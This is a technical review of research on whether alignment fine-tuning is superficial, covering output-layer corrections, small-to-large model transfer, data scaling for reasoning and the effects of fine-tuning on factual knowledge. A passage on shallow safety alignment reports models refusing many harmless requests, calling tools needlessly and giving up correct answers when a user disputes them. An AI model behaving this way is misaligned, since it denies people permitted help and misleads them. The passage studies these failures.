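With the correction, the base model began "To find the total cost", as the aligned model had. It wrote a line for each item and got all three products right, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The correction supplied the layout, and with it most of the method, but did not fix the addition. Even when the base model was given the aligned model's own working, its top choice for the first digit of the total was 8, where the aligned model wrote 6.

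In another problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The corrected model set out its steps neatly but left out the three sessions a week, so it answered 180 metres instead of 540. The new layout was enough to get the right number in a problem about an alarm clock. The base model produced a long run of meaningless additions, while the corrected model broke the question into steps and reached the correct total of 22 rings, though it called them seconds.

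Chen and colleagues concluded that the correction changes the style of answers, while reasoning and the use of context need deeper changes. Their examples show that style and reasoning overlap, because a step-by-step style changes what the model calculates. This fits the wide reading of the hypothesis better than the narrow one. The scores also can't separate style from reasoning. GSM8K scoring depends only on the final number, so the bakery answer gets no credit even though its method and multiplications are correct.

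### Why a linear layer?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to restrict superficiality to knowledge that a model encodes linearly. The original hypothesis does not limit superficial changes to those the output layer can make. They compare the method to probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier on a model's internal states to find out what information the states contain. A linear classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and the correction may likewise fail to bring out an ability that the base model already has.

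The definition may also include too much, because changing only the output matrix could in principle teach a model a new fact, which few people would call a change of style. In a large model this matrix has over a hundred million numbers, and changing them could raise the score of one city's name whenever the state represents a question about a certain country's capital.

The corrected models' gains are a lower bound on the shallow part of alignment, if "shallow" means that the earlier layers can stay as they are, because the models made those gains without any change to those layers. A correction trained on more questions, or a different simple method, seems likely to recover more, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that tuning the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model.

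The layers that ordinary fine-tuning changes most are not necessarily the ones where changes help most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found the largest changes in the last layers. But training only the last fifth of a 1-billion-parameter model's layers gave a score of 13.5% on GSM8K, compared with 19% for training all of them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training just one of the three middle fifths gave 37.5%, compared with 28% for all layers.

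### Is safety behaviour shallow?

The correction worked best on safety, and other researchers have argued that safety behaviour in particular is shallow. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, proposed that safety training teaches a model to classify each request as one to fulfil or one to refuse. Their claim is narrower than that of Zhou and colleagues because it concerns a single decision, not everything a model knows or can do.

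Li and Kim also use "superficial" differently from Chen and colleagues. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* attributes the decision to refuse or comply to a small number of neurons, which need not be near the output. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measures depth by position in the response, and finds that base and aligned models differ less later in a response. It also notes that safety may be shallow in one of these senses and deep in another.

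Chen and colleagues' result is at least consistent with a simple decision between refusing and answering. If the corrected model refuses harmful requests and still answers ordinary ones, the base model's internal state must already distinguish the two, because that state is the output layer's only input. Testing the model on harmless requests that sound dangerous would show how well the state separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

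In *HeadEdit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on already aligned models. They collected pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompts and found the main directions in which the model's final internal states differed between them. When the model answered a new prompt, they weakened or reversed the part of its final state that lay along those directions before the state reached the output layer. This has the same effect as a small, temporary edit to the output matrix and needs no gradient-based training.

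After the edit, Qwen3-4B answered 72.2% of harmless requests, up from 57.3%. Its accuracy on harmless and unsafe requests together rose from 60.6% to 71.6%, so it had not simply become more compliant. A separate edit reduced how often the model called a software tool when none was needed, from 97.8% to 52.9%. Another made the model stick to a correct answer more often when a user disputed it, but its accuracy on that test rose only from 37.8% to 47.1%. Some of these mistakes seem to occur because the output layer makes poor use of information the model has, but many mistakes remained after the edits.

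Safety behaviour may be shallow only because of how developers train models. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) blame methods that rely on a model learning safety reasoning implicitly. In an NC State announcement, Li called for techniques that let a model keep reconsidering, as it writes a response, whether to continue.

### Moving the correction to a larger model

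If the correction mostly holds a general style of answering, it should also work on another model. ΔW itself can't be moved, because it depends on the internal state of the model it came from. But models in the same family usually share a vocabulary, so Chen and colleagues trained a second kind of correction that reads token scores instead:

change in scores = M × (the base model's k highest scores)

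M is a learned matrix, and the formula treats all scores outside the top k as zero. In one test, transfer from a 7B to a 13B model improved as k rose to about 500, then got worse. Chen and colleagues think the scores of unlikely tokens are closer to random noise, which differs from model to model.

They trained this correction on Llama-2-7B and its chat version, then applied it to the Llama-2-13B base model. The 13B model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, and its truthfulness score from 23% to 55%. The share of responses rated most harmful fell from 80% to zero. The 7B model reached only 11.1% in mathematics and 46% in truthfulness. The 13B model's higher scores must come from its own pretraining, since the correction contained nothing specific to it. In mathematics, however, the transferred correction did no better than URIAL, which brought the 13B model to 17.7%.

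### Combining models of different sizes

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, had already used token probabilities to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, takes the change that fine-tuning made to a small model and applies it to a large base model as it writes:

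P(token) ∝ P_large base(token) × P_small aligned(token) / P_small base(token)

If fine-tuning doubled a token's probability in the small model, the method doubles that token's probability in the large one, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. All three models must process the text at every step, but none of them needs further training.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small aligned model understands that the user wants a place but doesn't know which city is right. The large base model knows the city but may give the year instead. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

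| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small aligned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 60% | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| Paris | 35% | 20% | 49% | 86% |
| Another city | 5% | 20% | 49% | 12% |

The small models' ratio all but rules out the year, and the large model's knowledge favours Paris.

The method can also be reversed to combine a small base model with the change that fine-tuning made to a large one. Mitchell and colleagues tried both combinations with Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon models of 7 billion to 180 billion parameters. They prompted the models with 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and estimated how likely it was to satisfy a critical user.

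Large-scale pretraining with small-scale fine-tuning closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small aligned model and a large one, but it improved helpfulness less. Small-scale pretraining with large-scale fine-tuning mainly improved helpfulness.

The first result supports the knowledge claim, because the combined model became more accurate without any fine-tuning at the larger scale. The second result is harder to reconcile with the narrow reading that fine-tuning teaches only tone and layout. If that were true, a small model should learn nearly all of it, and fine-tuning a larger one should add little. But GPT-4's estimates of user satisfaction may have been higher for better-presented answers.

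The method also doesn't completely separate the two stages, because the ratio between a large aligned model and its base depends on the knowledge in both. If fine-tuning makes the large model more likely to produce a fact it learned in pretraining, the ratio will favour that fact, and some pretrained knowledge will pass to the small model along with the behaviour.

GPT-4's fact-checking was also imperfect, though it may have been more reliable than the human annotators'. On 100 answers, the two agreed only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained any error. Mitchell and colleagues carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

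### Passing on reasoning

Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, applied the same formula to reasoning. They took the change that reinforcement learning had made to a smaller Qwen2.5 model and added it to the 32-billion-parameter base model. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, easier than those in AIME:

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 32B base | 68.6% | 3.3% |
| 7B after reinforcement learning | 76.3% | 15.6% |
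| 32B base with the 7B model's change | 79.0% | 16.4% |
| 14B after reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 14.4% |
| 32B base with the 14B model's change | 80.7% | 18.3% |
| 32B after reinforcement learning | 81.3% | 27.6% |

The 14B model's change recovered 95% of the large model's possible gain on MATH500 and 62% on AIME, by Ouyang and colleagues' measure. These figures overstate the method's benefit because the 14B model was already much better than the 32B base model on both tests. The two models combined scored only 2.5 points higher on MATH500 and 3.9 points higher on AIME than the 14B model alone. A trained model also helped choose every token, as in Meng and colleagues' token swaps.

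The helper can be much smaller than the model it guides. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to guide a 32-billion-parameter model and reported a 21.5% relative improvement over the large model alone across six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding.

*Proxy OPD* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains the small model's change into the larger model, which then no longer needs the small model when answering. During training, the larger model writes its own responses and is trained to favour the tokens that reinforcement learning made more likely in the small model. A penalty keeps the larger model close to its starting point.

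Transferring what a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned in reinforcement learning to an 8-billion-parameter model gave the larger model an average mathematics score 8.3 points higher than ordinary distillation did. Ordinary distillation copies everything about the small model's predictions, including tendencies it had before reinforcement learning. The improvement suggests that what the small model learned is more useful to a larger model than the small model's predictions as a whole. But this training can alter the larger model's earlier layers, so the result doesn't show that changing the output layer alone would have been enough.

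## What more fine-tuning examples add to reasoning

If fine-tuning taught a model only how to format its answers, its scores should stop rising once it gets the format right. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning base models on increasing numbers of examples of a task and scoring them on standard benchmarks instead of by preference votes.

### What ten times the data buys

The experiments used Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), multi-hop questions, programming and following exact instructions. Training sets ranged from 0 to 10,000 examples, or up to the number available if a task had fewer (7,500 for GSM8K). Each training run made three passes through its set.

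Accuracy rose with the number of examples on every task, roughly following a power law:

P = a × D^(1/b)

P is the accuracy in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Ten times as much data multiplies the accuracy by 10^(1/b). For Llama-3 8B in mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so the multiplier is 10^(1/7.66), or 1.35. The fitted curves for this model give:

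| Task | b | At 100 examples | At 1,000 examples | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7.66 | 35.5% | 48.0% | 35% |
| Multi-hop questions | 7.77 | 20.9% | 28.1% | 34% |
| Exact instructions (Conifer data) | 11.90 | 45.7% | 55.5% | 21% |
| Exact instructions (Dolly data) | 21.12 | 38.5% | 42.9% | 12% |
| Programming | 23.43 | 33.0% | 36.5% | 10% |

The mathematics curve is close to the 46.5% the model scored after 1,000 examples. The multi-hop curve is well below the measured 36%, though that test had only 100 questions. The two rows for exact instructions differ because Conifer's prompts, unlike Dolly's, are full of constraints like those in the test.

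A power law like this can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Continuing the mathematics curve gives 65% at 10,000 examples, 87% at 100,000 and 118% at a million, so it has to flatten somewhere beyond the data. Each curve is also based on at most six data points. A logarithmic curve with the same values at 100 and 7,500 examples would stay within two percentage points of the power law in between, so the experiment shows that accuracy kept rising but gives little evidence about the curve's exact shape.

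The curves for different models did not cross, so a base model that was better at a task stayed better after tuning. On the fitted curves, Llama-2 7B reached about 22% in mathematics after 7,500 examples, while Llama-3 8B reached 36% after only 100. We would expect this if most of the ability comes from pretraining, even though the saturation claim fails.

### Which errors disappeared

To find out what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the wrong answers Llama-3 models gave before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. GPT-4o checked separately for a departure from the training format, a reasoning error and, in mathematics, an arithmetic error, so a mathematics answer could have all three.

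Most of the improvement in formatting came within the first 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as more examples were added, up to the full set. Scores therefore kept rising after the model had learned the format, which counts against the narrow reading of the hypothesis.

Raghavendra and colleagues also measured how closely each type of error followed the total number of mistakes. For Llama-3 8B in mathematics, r² (the share of variation that a straight line accounts for) was 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for formatting errors. This difference shows very little, because each figure comes from just four models and the untuned one made many errors of every kind, so anything that improved with tuning would follow the total closely. Formatting errors did so even though they hardly changed after the first 100 examples. Reasoning errors are also bound to follow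 the total if nearly every wrong answer contains one. The gap was wider for multi-hop questions, at 0.99 to 0.83, but the same problems apply.

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its test questions may have leaked into pretraining data. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore ran the tuned Llama-3 8B models on GSM1k, an unpublished set of similar problems. They found a similar rise, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the curve. But GSM1k was designed to resemble GSM8K, so this test can't show whether the models had become better at unfamiliar kinds of problem.

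### Fourteen million solutions

*OpenMathInstruct-2* (Toshniwal, Du and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to a far larger scale. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct wrote solutions to the training questions of GSM8K and of MATH, a harder benchmark of competition problems. It also wrote and solved new questions, for a total of 14 million solutions to about 600,000 questions. After training on all of them, the Llama-3.1-8B base model solved 67.8% of MATH's test problems, compared with 51.9% for Meta's tuned version.

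Accuracy was still rising at 14 million solutions, but most of the gain probably came much earlier. One million solutions were enough to beat Meta's version, so the other 13 million added less than 16 points. The base model probably started below 30%, because training it on its own solutions brought it to only 30.1% on a separate set of MATH problems.

"More examples" can mean more questions or more solutions to the same questions. Toshniwal and colleagues held the number of solutions at 256,000 and raised the number of different questions from 1,000 to 6,500, which improved accuracy by 10.5 points. They also found that in sets of 256,000 or more solutions, replacing up to 20% with wrong ones did little or no harm.

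On AIME 2024, the same 8B model solved only 3 of the 30 problems, and a 70B model tuned on 5 million of the solutions solved 4. Within months, models from two other groups scored far higher on this exam after being fine-tuned on a thousand examples or fewer.

### Strong reasoning from a thousand examples

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 800 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 problems, mostly in mathematics and science.

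| | LIMO | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 800 | 1,000 |
| Models that wrote the solutions | DeepSeek-R1 and two others | Gemini Flash Thinking |
| AIME 2024, before and after | 16.5% → 63.3% | 26.7% → 50.0% |
| MATH500, before and after | 79.4% → 95.6% | 84.0% → 92.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA), before and after | 48.0% → 70.7% | 49.0% → 56.6% |

The "before" scores differ even though the starting model is the same, partly because Ye and colleagues averaged four sampled attempts at each AIME problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues used a single greedy attempt. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

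Both groups discarded nearly all the problems they had collected. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions and kept 2,125 that a strong reasoning model solved in only one to three of 32 attempts. They then ranked the solutions with a formula that rewarded length, checking words such as "verify", tentative words such as "perhaps" and connectives such as "therefore". Training on higher-scoring solutions gave better results on the same 500 problems. The formula does not measure the mathematics itself, so the way a solution is worked through seems to matter a great deal. But long solutions also train a model to write more steps, which gives it more room to calculate.

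Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,000 problems and selected a thousand for quality, difficulty and variety. The model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 after tuning on those, 36.7% after tuning on a random thousand, and 26.7% after tuning on a thousand chosen only for variety, which was no better than the untuned model. Tuning on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, a difference of one problem from the selected thousand. They concluded that the full set offered no substantial gain, but their 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so they could easily have missed a large benefit from the extra data.

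More data helped in Ye and colleagues' experiment too. AIME accuracy was 57.5% after 400 examples, 63.3% after 800 and 69.6% after 2,000. Fivefold more data therefore added 12 points, although the first 400 examples brought the largest gain and Ye and colleagues stress the diminishing returns beyond 800. MATH500 accuracy rose only from 94.8% to 95.8%, because it had much less room to improve than AIME accuracy.

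Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining and that the thousand examples "just" activated it, and they compare this with the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the training solutions correct, which supports their view. So many mistakes would presumably harm a model that was learning mathematics from the solutions, but might not harm one that was learning to work at length and check its work. However, a solution with a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps, so the model may have learned some mathematics as well.

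### The starting model

Both experiments started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rather than a base model. Qwen's own post-training may have supplied some of the reasoning that the new examples brought out. The s1 result shows only that the model mostly had its reasoning ability before the last thousand examples, although *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) treats it as showing that the ability is latent in pretrained weights.

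How well the method works depends heavily on the model. The older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat scored 9.2% on AIME 2024 and 65.2% on MATH500 after Ye and colleagues trained it on the same 800 examples. It has the same architecture as the Qwen2.5 model, and Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to better pretraining data in Qwen2.5, especially in mathematics and code. This is probably mostly right, but the two models also had different post-training. Size matters too. The 3B version of Qwen2.5 scored 2.5% on AIME, and the 72B version scored 68.3%.

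The examples did little for a smaller model from another family. In *Input-Time Scaling* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B scored between 2.5% and 10.8% on AIME 2024 after training on LIMO's data in nine setups. Ye and colleagues cite Llama 3 as an example of a model pretrained on a huge amount of mathematics, about 3.7 trillion tokens. If that figure is right, pretraining on a lot of mathematical text is not enough by itself, although an 8B model may be too small for this exam.

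The kind of text may matter more than the amount. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* that Qwen models already check their work, backtrack and set subgoals, and say that Llama models lack these habits. Toshniwal and colleagues note that the specialist model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had trained on more than a trillion tokens of machine-written mathematical reasoning. If a developer puts that much worked reasoning into earlier training, a few hundred examples at the end may be enough, but the model has still seen an enormous number of examples overall.

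None of this refutes Ye and colleagues' hypothesis, which applies only to models that have "comprehensively encoded" the relevant knowledge in pretraining. But it does mean we can't say that 800 examples are enough for reasoning in general. Leaked test questions are a smaller worry, since the first version of LIMO, trained on 817 examples, scored 44.6% on the newly held AIME 2025, according to the project's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025).

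### Where a thousand examples stop being enough

To learn which problems fine-tuning makes solvable, Sun and colleagues sorted the AIME 2024 problems into four levels of difficulty and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 50 to 20,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

On the medium problems, the untuned model was right about 10% of the time, and a model tuned on about a thousand solutions was right about 90% of the time. This improvement required at least 500 long solutions in R1's style. The field of mathematics they covered made no difference, so the model evidently learned a general way of working rather than the methods of one field, such as geometry. Gemini's solutions to the same questions worked less well. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the s1 project switched to R1's solutions for its later version, s1.1.

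On the hard problems, a thousand examples brought accuracy to only about 25%. Accuracy then rose with the logarithm of the number of examples until it levelled off near 65%. Public models tuned from the same starting model on roughly 114,000 and 1 million solutions did not exceed that level, though models that used reinforcement learning or external tools did. All of these early-2025 models struggled on the hardest problems.

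Sun and colleagues defined the levels partly by how well LIMO and s1.1 had done on each problem. A problem that those models had failed would not have counted as medium, so this definition exaggerates the jump on medium problems. The slow rise on the hard problems is more informative, and it contradicts the idea that a thousand examples are as good as any larger number. Sun and colleagues also found that careful selection added only about one point over random selection, compared with 13 in the s1 experiment. The s1 pool contained many easy questions and Gemini's solutions, so a random sample from it may have been worse.

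Agents that work over many steps may need far more examples. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a model learned to fix software problems from records of expert work. Its success rate rose from 6.2% with no examples to 57.8% with 60,000. The rate again grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, and it began to level off only beyond 48,000. The model also took fewer turns per problem, about 94 instead of 115.

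The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than the amount, and that adding data can hurt. For example, Ye and colleagues found that training their starting model on 100,000 solutions from the NuminaMath collection lowered its AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) raises a different doubt about all these curves. At the same batch size, sixteen passes through 3,200 examples take as many weight updates as one pass through 51,200. With the number of updates held equal, repeating a smaller set of long solutions gave substantially better results than using a larger set once. This advantage held across several models and benchmarks, and nobody yet has a good explanation for it. The advantage may not extend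 to other kinds of data, since repeating customer-support examples badly damaged a model's ability to follow instructions in the experiment described earlier.

Most of the scaling experiments fixed the number of passes through the training data, so a larger training set also meant longer training. In Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics runs, 1,000 examples gave 375 updates and 7,500 gave about 1,400. In Sun and colleagues' runs, 1,000 examples gave about 160 updates and 20,000 gave about 3,100. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the additional updates rather than from anything in the additional examples.

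### New ability or more reliable access

Even when the examples do cause a rise, the model may have gained new abilities or may be using old ones more reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues argue that models don't learn their abilities entirely in pretraining, because they can improve their reasoning in post-training "or learn to apply it effectively". The quoted alternative is close to the wide reading of the hypothesis.

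An average score can't show whether training made a model more reliable on problems it could already solve or enabled it to solve new ones. Suppose a model's accuracy on 100 problems rises from 20% to 50%. It may have gone from solving every problem in 20% of attempts to solving every problem in 50%, or from always solving the same 20 problems to always solving 50. Making 20 attempts per problem before the training would have distinguished these cases, because nearly every problem would have had at least one success in the first case, while 80 problems would have had none in the second.

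Small improvements in reliability can produce large rises in accuracy, because a long solution fails if any step fails. A model that gets each of five steps right 80% of the time solves the whole problem in 33% of attempts, if the steps are independent. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 77%. Sun and colleagues checked this on a geometry problem from AIME 2024 by asking about each of four steps separately, with eight attempts at each:

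| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 25% | 19% | 12.5% |
| s1.1 | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 33% | 37.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 75% |

QwQ-32B had much more post-training, including reinforcement learning. LIMO got each step right some of the time, and its low score came mostly from the last step. More generally, Sun and colleagues found that with several attempts, models tuned on small sets could solve as many AIME problems as DeepSeek-R1, although their average accuracy was much lower. *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (2024) had similarly described smaller models' failures as instability that more fine-tuning data reduces.

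This is good evidence that much of the gain beyond the first thousand examples is in reliability, but it doesn't settle what the first thousand do. Before tuning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct failed all its attempts at half of the medium problems. Those failures don't prove that it lacked the ability to solve them, because a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail eight attempts in a row 66% of the time.

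A better test would sample the untuned model hundreds of times on each problem that it solves only after fine-tuning, with a prompt that encourages long solutions. Finding correct solutions among those samples would support the explanation that fine-tuning made the model more reliable, while finding none would suggest that it added a new ability. Researchers would have to check the reasoning as well as the answers, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a thousand random guesses would have a 63% chance of including the right one. This kind of test has mostly been run on models trained with reinforcement learning.

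Another approach is to train a model on its own correct solutions, which can't contain a method it never uses. Toshniwal and colleagues trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model either on its own solutions or on those of the 405B model, using the same questions and the same number of solutions to each. It solved 30.1% of MATH problems after training on its own solutions and 37.9% after training on the larger model's. The larger model's solutions may have taught it something new, but Toshniwal and colleagues suspect that more of the small model's solutions had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. If so, the 7.8-point difference may only reflect fewer flawed examples.

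## Whether fine-tuning adds, loses or uses factual knowledge

A model that improves at mathematics after fine-tuning may be reasoning better with the same facts, so the experiments on reasoning do little to test the claim about knowledge. Fine-tuning could add new facts, damage old ones, or change how reliably the model uses the facts it has. All three can happen in one training run, and an overall score would not separate them.

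### Sorting facts by what the model already knew

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, separated these effects by testing what a model knew before they trained it. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and short questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They put each question to the model in ten different prompts, each with four solved examples, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. The 170 answers placed the question in one of four categories:

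| Category | Correct answers before training | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes correct | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers ever correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | No answer correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

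A model might have stored a fact even if it answers wrongly 170 times, but sorting facts into known and unknown this way seems to have worked. After fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size, each about six times as large as LIMA's, with different shares of facts the model didn't know. The test questions were about facts outside the training set, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

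The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference. By 50 passes the model could answer every training question, but it had become worse at answering the others. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results, with accuracy in percent:

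accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

Learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the training set therefore coincided with a loss of about 0.8 points. The unknown facts seem to be responsible, rather than the long training needed to learn them, because a model trained only on the known examples lost very little over the same 50 passes.

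Training on unknown facts alone did the most damage. The model trained this way correctly answered 95.6% of test questions about highly known facts at its best point, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

One remedy was to replace the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, and accuracy no longer fell with longer training. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all of them right, fewer than before, because it declined some it would have answered correctly.

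### Adding facts with less damage

That study used only PaLM 2-S. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93% within two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts.

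They also trained only some of the weights. A transformer's attention layers move information between tokens, while its feed-forward layers process each token separately. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B were:

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts outside the training set |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
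| All, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

When only its attention layers were trained, the model learned the right form of answer but almost none of the new facts. A model can therefore learn the form separately from the facts, at least for short questions.

To get the facts in without the damage, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then continued training on everything with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions:

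loss = ordinary training loss + D(saved copy‖current model)

The KL divergence here compares the two models' probabilities after a temperature of 0.5 has sharpened them. With the penalty, accuracy on old facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. *MixSD* (2026) has a similar aim but changes the training answers. It builds them partly from text the model generates when the correct answer is in its prompt, so the new fact comes in wording the model was already likely to generate.

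How much existing knowledge the model lost depended on which new facts it learned. Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the assignments, even when there were a million. Learning a million realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, but learning random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4.

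Their explanation is that a model stores facts about similar things in overlapping ways. When training teaches it that Bergadena is in Greece, the effect on an old fact about Milan is roughly

change in the score of "Greece" for Milan = η × a × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

Here η is the size of the training step, a measures how strongly the step pushes the model towards "Greece", and each k is the model's internal representation of a place. The product of two representations is large if they point in similar directions. It is small if one of them represents a random identifier, so learning a fact about that identifier hardly affects what the model has learned about Milan. Kaplan and colleagues present this as a simplified account that predicts which names do more damage, but not how much more. When they made names with four degrees of resemblance to real ones, the damage rose with the resemblance,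 as predicted, from 2.1 to 10.3 points for 10,000 facts.

Gekhman and colleagues had favoured another explanation, that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. They pointed out that accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set. The result with random identifiers suggests this is not the main cause, because the model could not have known those facts either, yet it lost little accuracy. Still, the damage may extend beyond similar names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

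Ordinary fine-tuning data contains fewer bare facts, and training on it did less damage. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 79.5% of the held-out factual questions correctly, compared with 82.0% for the base model. When only the attention layers were trained, it answered 86.0% correctly. Attention-only training also raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 38.8% to 47.2%, compared with 50.5% when all weights were trained. It therefore produced most of the improvement as an assistant, though it had added hardly any facts in the earlier experiment, which is good evidence for the knowledge claim.

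### Reasoning with a new fact

Each of the million invented facts stated which country a place is in, and the test repeated the training questions, so a model could pass it and still be unable to use the facts for anything else. Raghavendra and colleagues tested use as well as recall with Facts100, a set of 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ends. Each event has a direct question and a two-step question. For one event, the direct question is which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the two-step question is who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus). Her father's identity is an old fact, but the model needs the new fact to know that the question is about her.

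They compared the base model with a copy they had first fine-tuned on 2,700 other questions, many of which needed two steps. The copy had learned to recall a relevant event before answering, but its training data contained no news from after the cutoff. They then gave both models the new events, either by fine-tuning or by putting the relevant event in the prompt:

| | Direct, base model | Direct, reasoning-tuned | Two-step, base model | Two-step, reasoning-tuned |
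|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new facts | 8 | 32 | 12 | 27 |
| After fine-tuning on the events | 65 | 81 | 37 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 86 | 34 | 71 |

Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that a model tuned for reasoning is better at absorbing and using new knowledge. For fine-tuning, the models' scores before they were taught any new facts undermine this conclusion. On two-step questions, the reasoning-tuned model started 15 points ahead of the base model and finished 18 points ahead. It gained 28 points and the base model gained 25, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 questions. On direct questions the base model gained more, 57 points to 49, though it also had more room to improve. The direct questions were also the fine-tuning prompts, so those scores partly reflect memorisation.

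The conclusion is much better supported when the event is in the prompt. In that case, the base model gained 22 points on two-step questions and the reasoning-tuned model gained 44, so training on old facts made that model better at using a new fact in its prompt.

The base model answered only 49 direct questions correctly even though the prompt contained the answer. It had the information, so it must often have ignored the text or given no answer. Some of these failures occurred because base models are ordinarily unhelpful. A copy tuned on LIMA's examples scored 58 on direct questions and 48 on two-step questions with the event in the prompt. LIMA's data therefore closed 14 of the 37 points between the base and reasoning-tuned models on two-step questions, and closing the rest required practice at the task.

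The form of the training text also mattered. When Raghavendra and colleagues trained the base model on the events as plain text, it scored only 35 on direct questions and 16 on two-step questions. This is weak evidence about whether more pretraining could add the facts, because the model saw only one description of each event, three times, while in pretraining a model may see a well-known fact many times in different words.

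### Using old facts better

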